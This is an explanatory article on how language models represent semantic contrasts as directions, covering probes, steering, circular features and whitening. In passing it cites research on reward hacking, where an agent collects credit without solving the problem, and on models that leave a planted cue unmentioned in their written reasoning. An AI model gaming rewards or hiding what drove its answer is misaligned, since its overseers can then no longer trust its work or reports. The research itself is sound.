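# How regular the semantic dimensions learned by language models are, and what they look like where training does not force a distinction

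## What a semantic dimension is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It represents every word and every stretch of context as a vector, a long list of numbers. Many contrasts of meaning correspond to directions among those vectors. For example, shifting a vector one way or the other along one of these directions makes the text kinder or crueller. A *semantic dimension* is a contrast along which items can be ordered, such as from kind to cruel or from true to false. A *direction* is the vector that represents that dimension inside a particular model.

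Researchers use directions to identify what a model represents and to change what it writes. Both uses are much less valuable if the directions depend on one particular measurement or training run. So it matters how regular the directions are, and what happens to differences in meaning that training does not require a model to keep.

### From tokens to vectors

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it receives the start of a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty, called the *loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The model isn't separately taught what kindness is, so whatever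 it stores about kindness is there because it helped to predict tokens or because nothing in training removed it.

A language model first looks up each token's *embedding*, a vector stored in a table of weights called the embedding matrix. A token has the same embedding in every sentence, so the embedding is a poor guide to what the token means in context. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of someone who answers "Not too bad actually". Even though the speaker is fine, the embedding of "bad" points towards the negative.

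The layers above the lookup supply the context. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which starts as the embedding. Attention modules bring in information from other positions, and small feed-forward networks (MLPs) transform what is already at the position. Each module adds its output to the running vector. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all modules up to that layer, leaving aside some rescaling steps.

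At the top, each token has a second vector, its *unembedding vector*. The product of this vector with the final hidden state *h* is the token's score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when one compares two tokens:

log [ p(kind) / p(cruel) ] = (u_kind − u_cruel) · h

So arithmetic alone guarantees a direction at the output that separates "kind" from "cruel". Only experiments can show whether the same direction also orders "gentle" and "brutal", and whether anything like it exists in earlier layers.

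### Finding a direction

The oldest method uses antonyms. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) took ten antonym pairs for each of 28 dimensions. For each pair, they subtracted one word's embedding from the other's and scaled the difference to length one, so that no pair could dominate the average. They then averaged the ten results. The method needs no context, but it requires words that are single tokens and have opposites.

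Many contrasts have no such words. For these, researchers collect texts that express each pole, run them through the model, average the activations for each pole and subtract one average from the other. The result is the *difference of means*. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 contrasts, including genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking, where an agent collects credit without solving the problem. Language models wrote 1,000 short stories for each pole, in matched pairs with the same setup, genre and language, so that the subtraction removes what the two stories share. The team treats each pair of poles as the unit, because the same concept gives different directions when contrasted with different opposites.

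A *linear probe* also starts from labelled examples, but it fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that w · h + b predicts the label as well as possible. The direction is *w*. A difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, but a probe will use anything that separates them, including differences the researcher didn't consider.

A researcher using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not choose a contrast in advance. An SAE is a second, separately trained network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many dictionary entries at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry and guess what it represents. According to Barez and colleagues, an SAE retrained with a different *seed* (the number that fixes a training run's random choices) often recovers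 fewer than half of the same entries, even though the language model has not changed. A count of entries that fail to reappear is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about how regular the language model is.

### A worked example

Suppose embeddings had two coordinates instead of thousands. Let "kind" be (2, 3) and "cruel" be (−1, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8). The *projection* of a word onto d is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If "nurse" is at (3, 1), its projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

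| Word | Vector | Projection on d | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| nurse | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| tyrant | (1, −2) | −1.0 | −0.45 |
| cruel | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −0.99 |

The last column shows the projection divided by the length of the word's vector. This is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the direction, which Kozlowski and colleagues use as their score.

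*Steering* changes a word's projection by adding a multiple of d to its vector. Adding 2d to "tyrant" moves it to (2.2, −0.4) and raises its projection from −1.0 to 1.0. Its component at right angles to d does not change. In a real model, the later layers compute with the altered vector, so the output shifts. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector by 0.35 times its length, restored the original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word.

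Scherbakov and colleagues steered the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, at every position of an answer. Before steering, the model wrote a post on how hard work and opportunity let people change their circumstances; when steered towards helplessness, it wrote that people stay stuck in the bracket they were born into. Across about a thousand contrasts, another language model graded the steered answers for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best settings, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2, well short of full control.

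### Readable information and used information

A probe can predict kindness from a model's activations with 97% accuracy even if the model doesn't use the concept of kindness. This can happen in two ways.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, because an early layer can leave information in the residual stream that no later layer reads. The direct check is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. In the example above, subtracting the projection of "tyrant" on d leaves (1.6, −1.2), which scores zero on kind–cruel and is otherwise intact. If the model's answers about tyrants change, they depended on the direction. If they do not change, the test is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Steering is a similar test with a similar limitation. If a push along the direction changes the output,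 the direction *can* influence behaviour, but possibly through a route that the model does not normally use.

The other danger is that the probe may have learned the task without relying on information in the representation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can learn to pair the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" even if the representation encodes nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the standard check. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

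The test used ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older, recurrent design instead of the transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. An MLP probe, which can also learn curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the MLP probe could have got most of its score by memorising. The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points versus 31.4).

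Later work found limits to the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is trivial because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell sharply when the probes used representations from a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Both objections are reasons not to treat selectivity as a precise quantity, but a probe that does as well on random labels as on real ones still gives no evidence about meaning.

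The risk is acute for semantic dimensions because the word lists are short and the vectors long. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, dropped scientific topics with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because a linear classifier can separate any groups when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Kozlowski and colleagues had human ratings for 301 words and embeddings with more than a thousand coordinates, so a probe fitted to those ratings could have matched all of them perfectly, even if they had been shuffled. Their antonym method avoids this problem because it builds the direction without using the ratings. A probe's accuracy is evidence of a semantic dimension only when it is measured on words the probe was not fitted to.

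### Four meanings of "regular"

People who call semantic dimensions systematic may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

**One direction fits all words and contexts.** If this is true, the kind–cruel direction that orders people also orders weather, laws and tones of voice. The claim fails if a direction built from one sort of example misorders another sort, or if steering along that direction pushes some prompts the wrong way. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. A behaviour may therefore have several directions that work, rather than one.

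**A fresh sample gives the same direction.** This claim is about measurement within one model, and it can be tested by drawing new examples and computing the cosine between the old and new directions. Scherbakov and colleagues did this at several sample sizes. With 8 stories per pole, the direction correctly ranked pairs of unseen stories, one from each pole, 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Yet two directions built from separate sets of 8 had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine reached 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, and it was at least 0.994 between two halves of the full set of 1,000. Many different directions will separate two well-spaced groups, so good classification does not show that anyone has found *the* direction. Disagreement that persisted as the samples grew would count against the claim.

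**Another training run learns it.** To test this, researchers train the same design on the same data with a different seed. They can't directly compare directions from the two runs by cosine, because nothing in the residual stream singles out particular axes and the second run may have learned the same arrangement, but rotated. If the whole toy example is rotated by a quarter turn, d becomes (−0.8, 0.6) and its cosine with the old d is zero, although every word keeps the same projection onto d. Researchers therefore fit a rotation between the two spaces first, or compare how the two runs order the same items. The claim fails if the runs still disagree about held-out items after the best matching, or if one run has no direction that orders the items.

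**Another model family learns it.** Model families differ in training data, vocabulary, size and design, so agreement between them would suggest that the dimension comes from language, or from what people write about, more than from one training recipe. A well-trained model from another family that ordered the items differently, or had no direction that ordered them, would be evidence against the claim. Scherbakov and colleagues report a geometry shared across six models, a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of three families. This result compares families but doesn't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

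### When nothing rewards telling two things apart

All four claims concern contrasts that training gives a model some reason to represent. The other question is whether a model represents two things differently when nothing in training rewards telling them apart, and if so, whether the difference is accidental.

A postal carrier who delivers to two households with a shared letterbox can do the job without knowing which household is which, because all their letters go through the same slot. After a year, the carrier may think only of "the box at number 12". Or the two names may have stayed separate in the carrier's memory because they looked different on the first day and nothing ever pushed them together. Or the carrier may have learned the way to the box twice, once under each name, without noticing that it is the same box.

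A language model faces the same situation as the carrier when two contexts call for the same continuations. The difference between them is an *unforced distinction*, which the model can drop without raising its loss. A *forced distinction* is one the model must represent to predict well. The three outcomes produce different results when tested. If the model has merged the two contexts, no probe will separate them on new examples. If it represents them differently by accident, a probe may well separate them, but erasing the difference should not change the output, and a model trained from another seed may have a different gap or none. If the model has stored the same thing twice, what it learns under one name may not carry over to the other, much as a carrier who hears that the Kowalskis' box has moved might keep taking the Brandts' letters to the old one.

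## Whether one direction fits every word and context

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a single direction represents a contrast wherever it occurs. Scherbakov and colleagues trace it to the word arithmetic in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) and credit its formal version for transformers to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). In the familiar example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near the vector for "queen", which is possible only if the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

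Suppose a contrast has many pairs of words or texts, with *a* at one pole and *b* at the other. For the i-th pair, the hypothesis amounts to

b_i − a_i = α_i d + e_i, with α_i > 0

The direction d is the same for every pair, α_i is how far apart the two members are along d, and e_i is the rest of the difference between them. If the e_i are small, the difference vectors are nearly parallel. If they are large, d may describe the average difference but no individual pair well.

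### The pair test

The obvious test is to subtract the members of many word pairs and use cosines to measure how closely the differences align. These cosines need a baseline. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically within 0.016 of zero. But real activation spaces have a few directions with far more variance than the rest, so differences between unrelated words can align more closely than that. Random pairs of words are therefore a fairer baseline than random directions. Whitening the space, which gives every direction equal variance, also addresses this problem. Each pair should also be left out of the average it is compared with, because even ten difference vectors at right angles to one another would each have a cosine of 0.32 with their own average.

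The pairs must also share the same contrast, not just be opposites. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, studied the difference vectors of antonyms and synonyms in five embedding models. On word pairs that had no words in common with the training set, a linear classifier distinguished antonyms from synonyms with 47% to 52% accuracy, which is about chance. A small neural network reached 64% to 85%. The linear result counts against a general direction for "oppositeness", but not against a kind–cruel direction. Hot and cold differ along one dimension, big and small along another, and swapping the two words in a pair reverses the difference vector, so a linear rule has no consistent sign to learn.

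### How many examples a direction takes

A difference of means averages away the e_i, and a short calculation shows how fast. Let μ be the true gap between the average activations of the two poles. Let V be the variance of the examples around their own pole's average, added up over all coordinates and both poles. With n examples per pole, the squared error of the estimated gap is about V/n. Two estimates from separate samples share μ and have unrelated errors, so their cosine should be about

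nS / (1 + nS), where S = |μ|² / V

S is a signal-to-noise ratio. The low cosines that Scherbakov and colleagues found with 8 stories per pole imply an S between 0.08 and 0.11. With those values, the formula correctly predicts the much higher cosines they found with 128 stories per pole, so sampling error alone can explain why their small samples disagreed.

Yet a reproducible average doesn't establish the hypothesis. If half the pairs pointed north and half east, large random samples would all average close to north-east, even though no pair pointed that way. The pairs agree much less than their averages. When the team kept each story paired with the opposite-pole story that shared its setup, directions from separate sets of 250 pairs had a median cosine of 0.988 to 0.990. By the same formula, the directions from two single pairs would have a cosine of roughly 0.25 to 0.28. That is far above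 the baseline for random directions, but most of the difference between two matched stories is still something other than the named contrast.

In a harder test, the team left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time, built the direction from the remaining stories, and used it to rank the omitted ones. The median score was at least 0.993 in every case, where 1 means that every story from one pole outranks every story from the other. The direction itself still depends partly on which model wrote the stories. Two mixed halves of the corpus, with 500 stories per pole each, gave directions about 6 degrees apart, but the angle was about 30 degrees when one set of 500 came from a Qwen model and the other from a DeepSeek model. Even then, each direction sorted the other model's stories almost perfectly.

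The directions worked less well on ordinary text. The team searched real chats and web pages for the texts that scored highest on each pole, and a language model judge confirmed the concept in 49% to 54% of them.

### Accurate probes and unstable directions

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistent a sentiment direction is across samples in English and two West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, spread over 25 topics. The Hausa and Yoruba writers did not see the English messages. The team used ten topics to choose a layer in each of four open models. They divided the other fifteen topics into two groups, computed a difference-of-means direction from each group, and took the cosine between the two directions. The average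 cosine over 100 random divisions is the *split-half agreement*. All the pairs on a topic went into the same group, so that shared topics could not inflate the agreement.

| Language | Tokens per word | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 0.737–0.870 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.589–0.762 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.101–0.399 | 63–74% |

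These figures come from activations at the final token of each message. When the team changed the topics it used to choose the layer, the order of the languages stayed the same in all 77 usable comparisons, though every comparison drew on the same messages. Agreement is lower in languages with more tokens per word, but tokenisation may not be the cause, because there are only three languages and they also differ in grammar and in how much training data the models had for each.

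In Yoruba, the directions barely agree, yet probes still beat chance, though with only 63% accuracy. English shows the contrast between accuracy and agreement more clearly. At the chosen layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, a probe classified 99.2% of unseen messages correctly, but the weight vectors of probes fitted to separate halves of the topics had a cosine of only 0.397. Differences of means from the same halves had a cosine of 0.812.

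A probe can be accurate even when its direction is unstable, because classification needs only part of the gap between the two poles, while every error affects the cosine, including errors in coordinates that have nothing to do with sentiment. Suppose the poles' centres lie six standard deviations apart along the true direction, with equal scatter in every direction. An estimated direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one still separates the centres by three standard deviations, enough to rank a random pair correctly 98% of the time. If a second estimate is equally poor and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the cosine between the two estimates is 0.25. The probes can vary even more because each had only about thirty training pairs for thousands of coordinates. Said and colleagues similarly suggest that different topics offer different predictive features, but they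 did not test this explanation.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a direction, either. The best Yoruba figure, 0.399, came from about 30 pairs in each half. If the formula above applies, agreement of 0.9 would require about 400 pairs, and probably more because messages on the same topic are not independent. The study is too small to show whether the representation of Yoruba sentiment is less regular or just noisier.

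A direction can have high agreement because it measures message length. In AfroLlama, one of the four models, averaging over all tokens of the Yoruba messages produced a direction with an agreement of 0.943 on the topics used to choose the layer. But that direction had a cosine of 0.997 with one separating long messages from short ones. To avoid selecting such directions, the team rejected any layer where that cosine reached 0.15.

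### When steering works

Steering works better for some behaviours than others, which would not happen if the linear hypothesis held equally well for all of them. Braun examined 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. Steering was more reliable when the individual difference vectors had a high cosine with their average, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along that average. The first measure is close to the pair test, so steering works better for behaviours that come closer to satisfying the linear hypothesis.

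Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They added increasing multiples of a vector and recorded the score of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one. They defined *steerability* as the slope of the resulting line. Their best predictor was the ratio S defined above, which correlated with steerability at between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. Behaviours that steer well therefore tend to be those whose directions settle after few examples. Braun's alignment measure predicted steerability nearly as well, but the number of dimensions that the difference vectors occupy predicted it poorly. These results are correlational and cover multiple-choice answers rather than free writing.

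Braun attributes the failures to the model's representation, which a straight line approximates badly in the hard cases. Bhattarai and Alhanai favour the explanation that a good line exists but the estimate misses it. They simulated activations from a known direction plus a random mixture of other features. The rank correlation between S and the estimate's cosine with the known direction was 0.91, compared with −0.33 for the number of other active features and essentially zero for the overlap between features. But the simulation gave every concept a straight direction, so it can't be evidence against Braun's explanation.

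More data would distinguish a noisy estimate from a curved representation, because it would fix only the noise. In the 1,036-concept study, the directions were almost perfectly reproducible, yet steering still fell well short of full control. At the greatest strength, pushing Qwen3-8B towards the first-named pole of each pair produced heavily repetitive text in 16.6% of answers, compared with 47.0% when pushing it towards the opposite pole. Noise in the estimate is unlikely to explain these results, so some of the problem must lie in the model or in the crude method of adding one fixed vector at every token.

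### Concepts that need a circle

A single line is the wrong shape for some concepts, however much data one has. If Monday to Sunday are on a line at positions 0 to 6, Sunday is as far as possible from Monday, even though Monday is the next day. On a circle, with day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), every day is equally close to both its neighbours, and "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

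Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 (2019) and Mistral 7B (2023). They grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around one circle and the months around another.

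A feature that looks two-dimensional might be two one-dimensional features, so the team needed a test. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in one of two ways. It may separate into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude roughly might, or it may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, as with breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is *irreducible*.

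Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the team measured how close they come. The *separability index* is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. It is high for a circle, because knowing the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical ones. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. A high separability index and a low mixture index both suggest irreducibility. GPT-2's weekdays had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. When the team ranked 1,000 groups of dictionary entries on the two measures combined, weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

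They also checked whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, answered 29 and 143 correctly. They then replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. This is strong evidence that the model uses the circle, since hardly anything else was left at that token to carry the information. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

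The circle formed by the days of the week refutes the claim that every concept lies along one line. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, though, and Engels and colleagues call such features linear in that sense. The days of the week also have no opposite ends, so their circle is no reason to doubt that a contrast like kind–cruel lies along one line. It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

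### Directions that turn with the context

A direction can also be straight within one context but point somewhere slightly different in another. Scherbakov and colleagues fed the same stories to three model families in five formats, including bare text, a user's message and an assistant's reply. The average cosine between a concept's directions in two formats ranged from 0.897 to 0.983, depending on the model and the formats. Changing the format mostly turns the whole set of concept directions together. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the movement across all 1,036 concepts, compared with less than 1% if the movement had been random.

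Bigger changes of context produce bigger differences. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models questions with a planted cue to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a snippet of metadata. They built vectors to make a model mention the cue in its written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors from three of the four cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, well above chance but well below the 1 of identical directions. But a vector built from one cue worked about as well on the others. The size of the effect depended on where the team applied the vector. With the professor's opinion as the cue, mentions rose by 26 percentage points on one question set and by 6 on another. Two smaller models showed little consistent effect.

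Nguyen and colleagues also found no relation between how well a probe could detect acknowledgment of the cue and how well steering worked. This seems to conflict with the results on separability, which came from 38 datasets. But it is weak evidence against them, because Nguyen and colleagues compared only four cues per model and their probes were not far above chance.

Whether directions rotate over the course of a conversation is a separate question. Scherbakov and colleagues set models to work as coding agents on tasks with impossible tests. As failures accumulated, activations in all three model families drifted towards the fear pole of one contrast. The team measured this drift along fixed vectors, so it shows that the model's state moved along a direction, but not whether the direction itself changed. Testing this would require rebuilding the vector from examples at several stages of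 the conversation and comparing the results.

### Which concepts have clean directions

How quickly a contrast's direction settles varies by subject matter across the 1,036 contrasts. All five contrasts between uniformity and diversity, and all five between styles of leadership, were in the fastest third in every model. All six about honour and shame were in the slowest third, as were at least six of the seven classical moral dilemmas. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, egoism versus altruism, and pursuing the true goal versus a mistaken substitute were all in the slowest 5%.

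Vocabulary explains much of this. The direction settled more slowly when the two sets of stories used more similar words, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. A liar and an honest witness can use nearly the same words but differ in how those words relate to the facts of the story, so honesty makes up a smaller part of what separates the texts. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the examples, and researchers should collect more of them to find a direction for honesty than for leadership style.

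Sensitivity to format has almost no correlation with slow convergence. The contrasts that were steadiest across formats were mostly emotional or physical, such as comforting versus tormenting and violence versus safety. Those that rotated most concerned the presentation of a response: verbosity, showing one's working, and mentioning one's own training. Scherbakov and colleagues say this happens because a new format changes the register of the text, and the directions for register rotate with it. But formality versus casualness, surely a contrast of register, was among the six steadiest, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

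Within one model, the linear hypothesis is best supported for emotional and physical contrasts, whose directions hardly change with the prompt. A direction for verbosity or shown reasoning is most reliable in the format that produced it. Honesty and loyalty have reproducible directions, but these are averages over examples whose individual directions vary widely, so an estimate from a small sample can be far off. Researchers need a plane, rather than a single direction, to represent days and months.

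## How the dimensions within a model are correlated

People who call something soft also tend to call it kind. If a language model's soft–hard and kind–cruel directions overlap in the same way, steering a text towards softness will also make it kinder. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the overlap is an accident of fitting many directions into one space or an association the model learned because it is common throughout the language.

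### The semantic differential

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm–cold or ugly–beautiful, a method called the *semantic differential*. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, the main finding was that ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales depend mostly on three underlying dimensions: *evaluation* (good or bad), *potency* (strong or weak) and *activity* (active or passive). The same three appeared in many countries, so they may be universal.

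The standard tool for this kind of reduction is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It finds the weighted sum of scales that varies most across words, called the first component, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With two scales of equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, the first component accounts for (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the variance.

Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston recently repeated the survey with 1,750 people in the United States, using the 360 words from a 1958 study. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale. Researchers can use these data to test whether a language model's directions correlate with one another in the same way as people's ratings.

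### The same structure in embeddings

Kozlowski and colleagues compared these ratings with the embeddings of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at three sizes. They kept 28 scales and the 301 words that are single tokens. In symbols, their antonym-pair direction, with N = 10, is

d = (1/N) Σ_j (a_j⁺ − a_j⁻) / |a_j⁺ − a_j⁻|

where a_j⁺ and a_j⁻ are the embeddings of the two words in pair j. A word's cosine with d is the counterpart of its human rating. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. At 0.7, the cosine accounts for about half the variance in people's average ratings; at 0.3, it accounts for less than a tenth. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed the same patterns more weakly.

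The relations between scales matched the survey more closely. The team computed the correlation between every two scales in the survey, and again in the word scores from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two sets of 378 correlations had a correlation of 0.82, or 0.73 when the team scored the whole vocabulary instead of the survey words. The cosines between the directions, which do not depend on the words scored, had a correlation of 0.76 with the survey correlations. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

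The top three components explained 40% to 55% of the variance in the word scores. With 28 unrelated scales, each component would explain 3.6% on average, or 11% for three. Sampling noise inflates the largest components, but with 301 words it would raise the top three to only about 17%.

The first component was evaluation in every Gemma model, and the good–bad scale contributed most to it. The third was roughly activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. The second component's strongest scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and its extreme words included "plain" and "spicy", so Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy" rather than potency. Potency was not very distinct in the survey either, where the second component depended most on passive–active and slow–fast, and only its extreme words, such as "soft" and "army", suggested power.

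### Middle layers

Embeddings are only the input to a model, and researchers usually steer in the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) therefore repeated the embedding analysis on residual-stream activations from two Llama 3 models in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all tokens. This let them keep all 360 words, including those with more than one token.

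| | Gemma 3 embeddings | Llama 3 middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Top three components of the word scores | 40–55% | over 70% |
| Top three components of the directions | – | over 45% (3B), over 33% (70B) |
| Average share of three components if scales were unrelated | 11% | 9% |

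The gap between 70% for the word scores and 33% to 45% for the directions matters. For two directions f and g, the covariance of the word scores is

cov(w · f, w · g) = fᵀ Σ g

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If the words vary equally in every direction, this depends only on the angle between f and g. If they vary far more in a few directions, even scores on two perpendicular directions can be strongly correlated. Part of the 70% must therefore come from the shape of the cloud of words. The lower figures are better evidence about the directions themselves, and they are still several times what unrelated directions would give.

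Neither result means that a model merges the dimensions. When two directions have a cosine of 0.3, 91% of each one's squared length is orthogonal to the other, so the model can still easily represent something as kind but hard. A much stronger finding would be that the concepts are joined, meaning that the model fails to separate them even in cases where they differ.

### Off-target effects

If two directions overlap, steering along one also moves the vector along the other. Let f and g be directions of length one. Adding a step of size a along f gives

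(w + a f) · g = w · g + a cos(f, g)

In the earlier toy space, the kind–cruel direction was (0.6, 0.8). If soft–hard is (1, 0), the cosine between the two is 0.6. Moving "tyrant" two units toward kindness, from (1, −2) to (2.2, −0.4), therefore also raises its softness score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, from 1.0 to 2.2.

A researcher could avoid the side effect on softness by first subtracting the part of the kindness direction that overlaps with softness, which leaves (0, 0.8). Adding twice this vector moves "tyrant" to (1, −0.4). Softness stays at 1.0, but kindness now rises by only 1.28 because the overlapping part also contributed to kindness.

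The formula guarantees that the projection changes, but the model's answers might stay the same. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues steered each word along one direction and checked the answers on every other scale. The side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest Gemma model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the two larger models but still substantial.

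Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship in the middle layers. They added the vector only at the tokens of the word being tested, so it could not directly push the model towards a particular answer. Both the intended effects and the side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, so the larger model seems harder to steer in general, and its dimensions are not necessarily more independent.

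### Whitening and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts *causally separable* if one can change without affecting the other, as with a noun's language and the sex of the person it refers to. They choose an *inner product*, the rule that determines lengths and angles, so that the directions for such concepts are at right angles and do not overlap.

They have this choice because the ordinary inner product is not special. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, one can change the coordinates of the token vectors and make a matching change to the hidden states without altering the model's predictions. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, give the form that Park and colleagues use:

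⟨x, y⟩_C = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Taking the *causal inner product* of two vectors is the same as whitening them, by multiplying each by Σ^(−1/2), and then taking their ordinary dot product.

Suppose the token vectors have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Let kind–cruel be (2, 1) and soft–hard be (2, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The tokens vary most along the first coordinate, which is also the component the two directions share. If that coordinate stands for general goodness, whitening has shrunk the dimension that comes out first in semantic differential studies.

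The new inner product also gives a way to choose a steering vector. Adding a vector s to the final hidden state changes the log-odds between "soft" and "hard" by (u_soft − u_hard) · s. With s = (2, 1), the change is 3. With s = Σ⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.5, 1), the change is 1 − 1 = 0, while the log-odds of "kind" against "cruel" still rise by 2. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the causal inner product as mainly a way to unite three definitions of a linear concept, one of which is that a linear probe can measure it. In this example, multiplying a direction made from word pairs by Σ⁻¹ gives the steering vector.

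When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between dimensions is meaningful, because people's judgements of kindness draw on a general sense of good and bad that whitening suppresses.

That explanation is plausible, but whitening could also reduce agreement with human ratings by amplifying noise, since it enlarges the directions in which tokens vary least. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the causal inner product also computes the covariance Σ over tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so a rare fragment counts as much as a common word. Park and colleagues were not trying to match human ratings. The overlap between dimensions is worth keeping for predicting how people see a word, but there is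 reason to remove it when the aim is to change one attribute alone.

Some relationships between dimensions remain after whitening. Marinov and colleagues built directions for 28 contrasts between pairs of languages, such as English–French, in three models. After whitening, the directions for most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, though they caution that this can happen in any high-dimensional space. The exceptions are more informative because they tended to involve related languages.

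### Orthogonality in hierarchies

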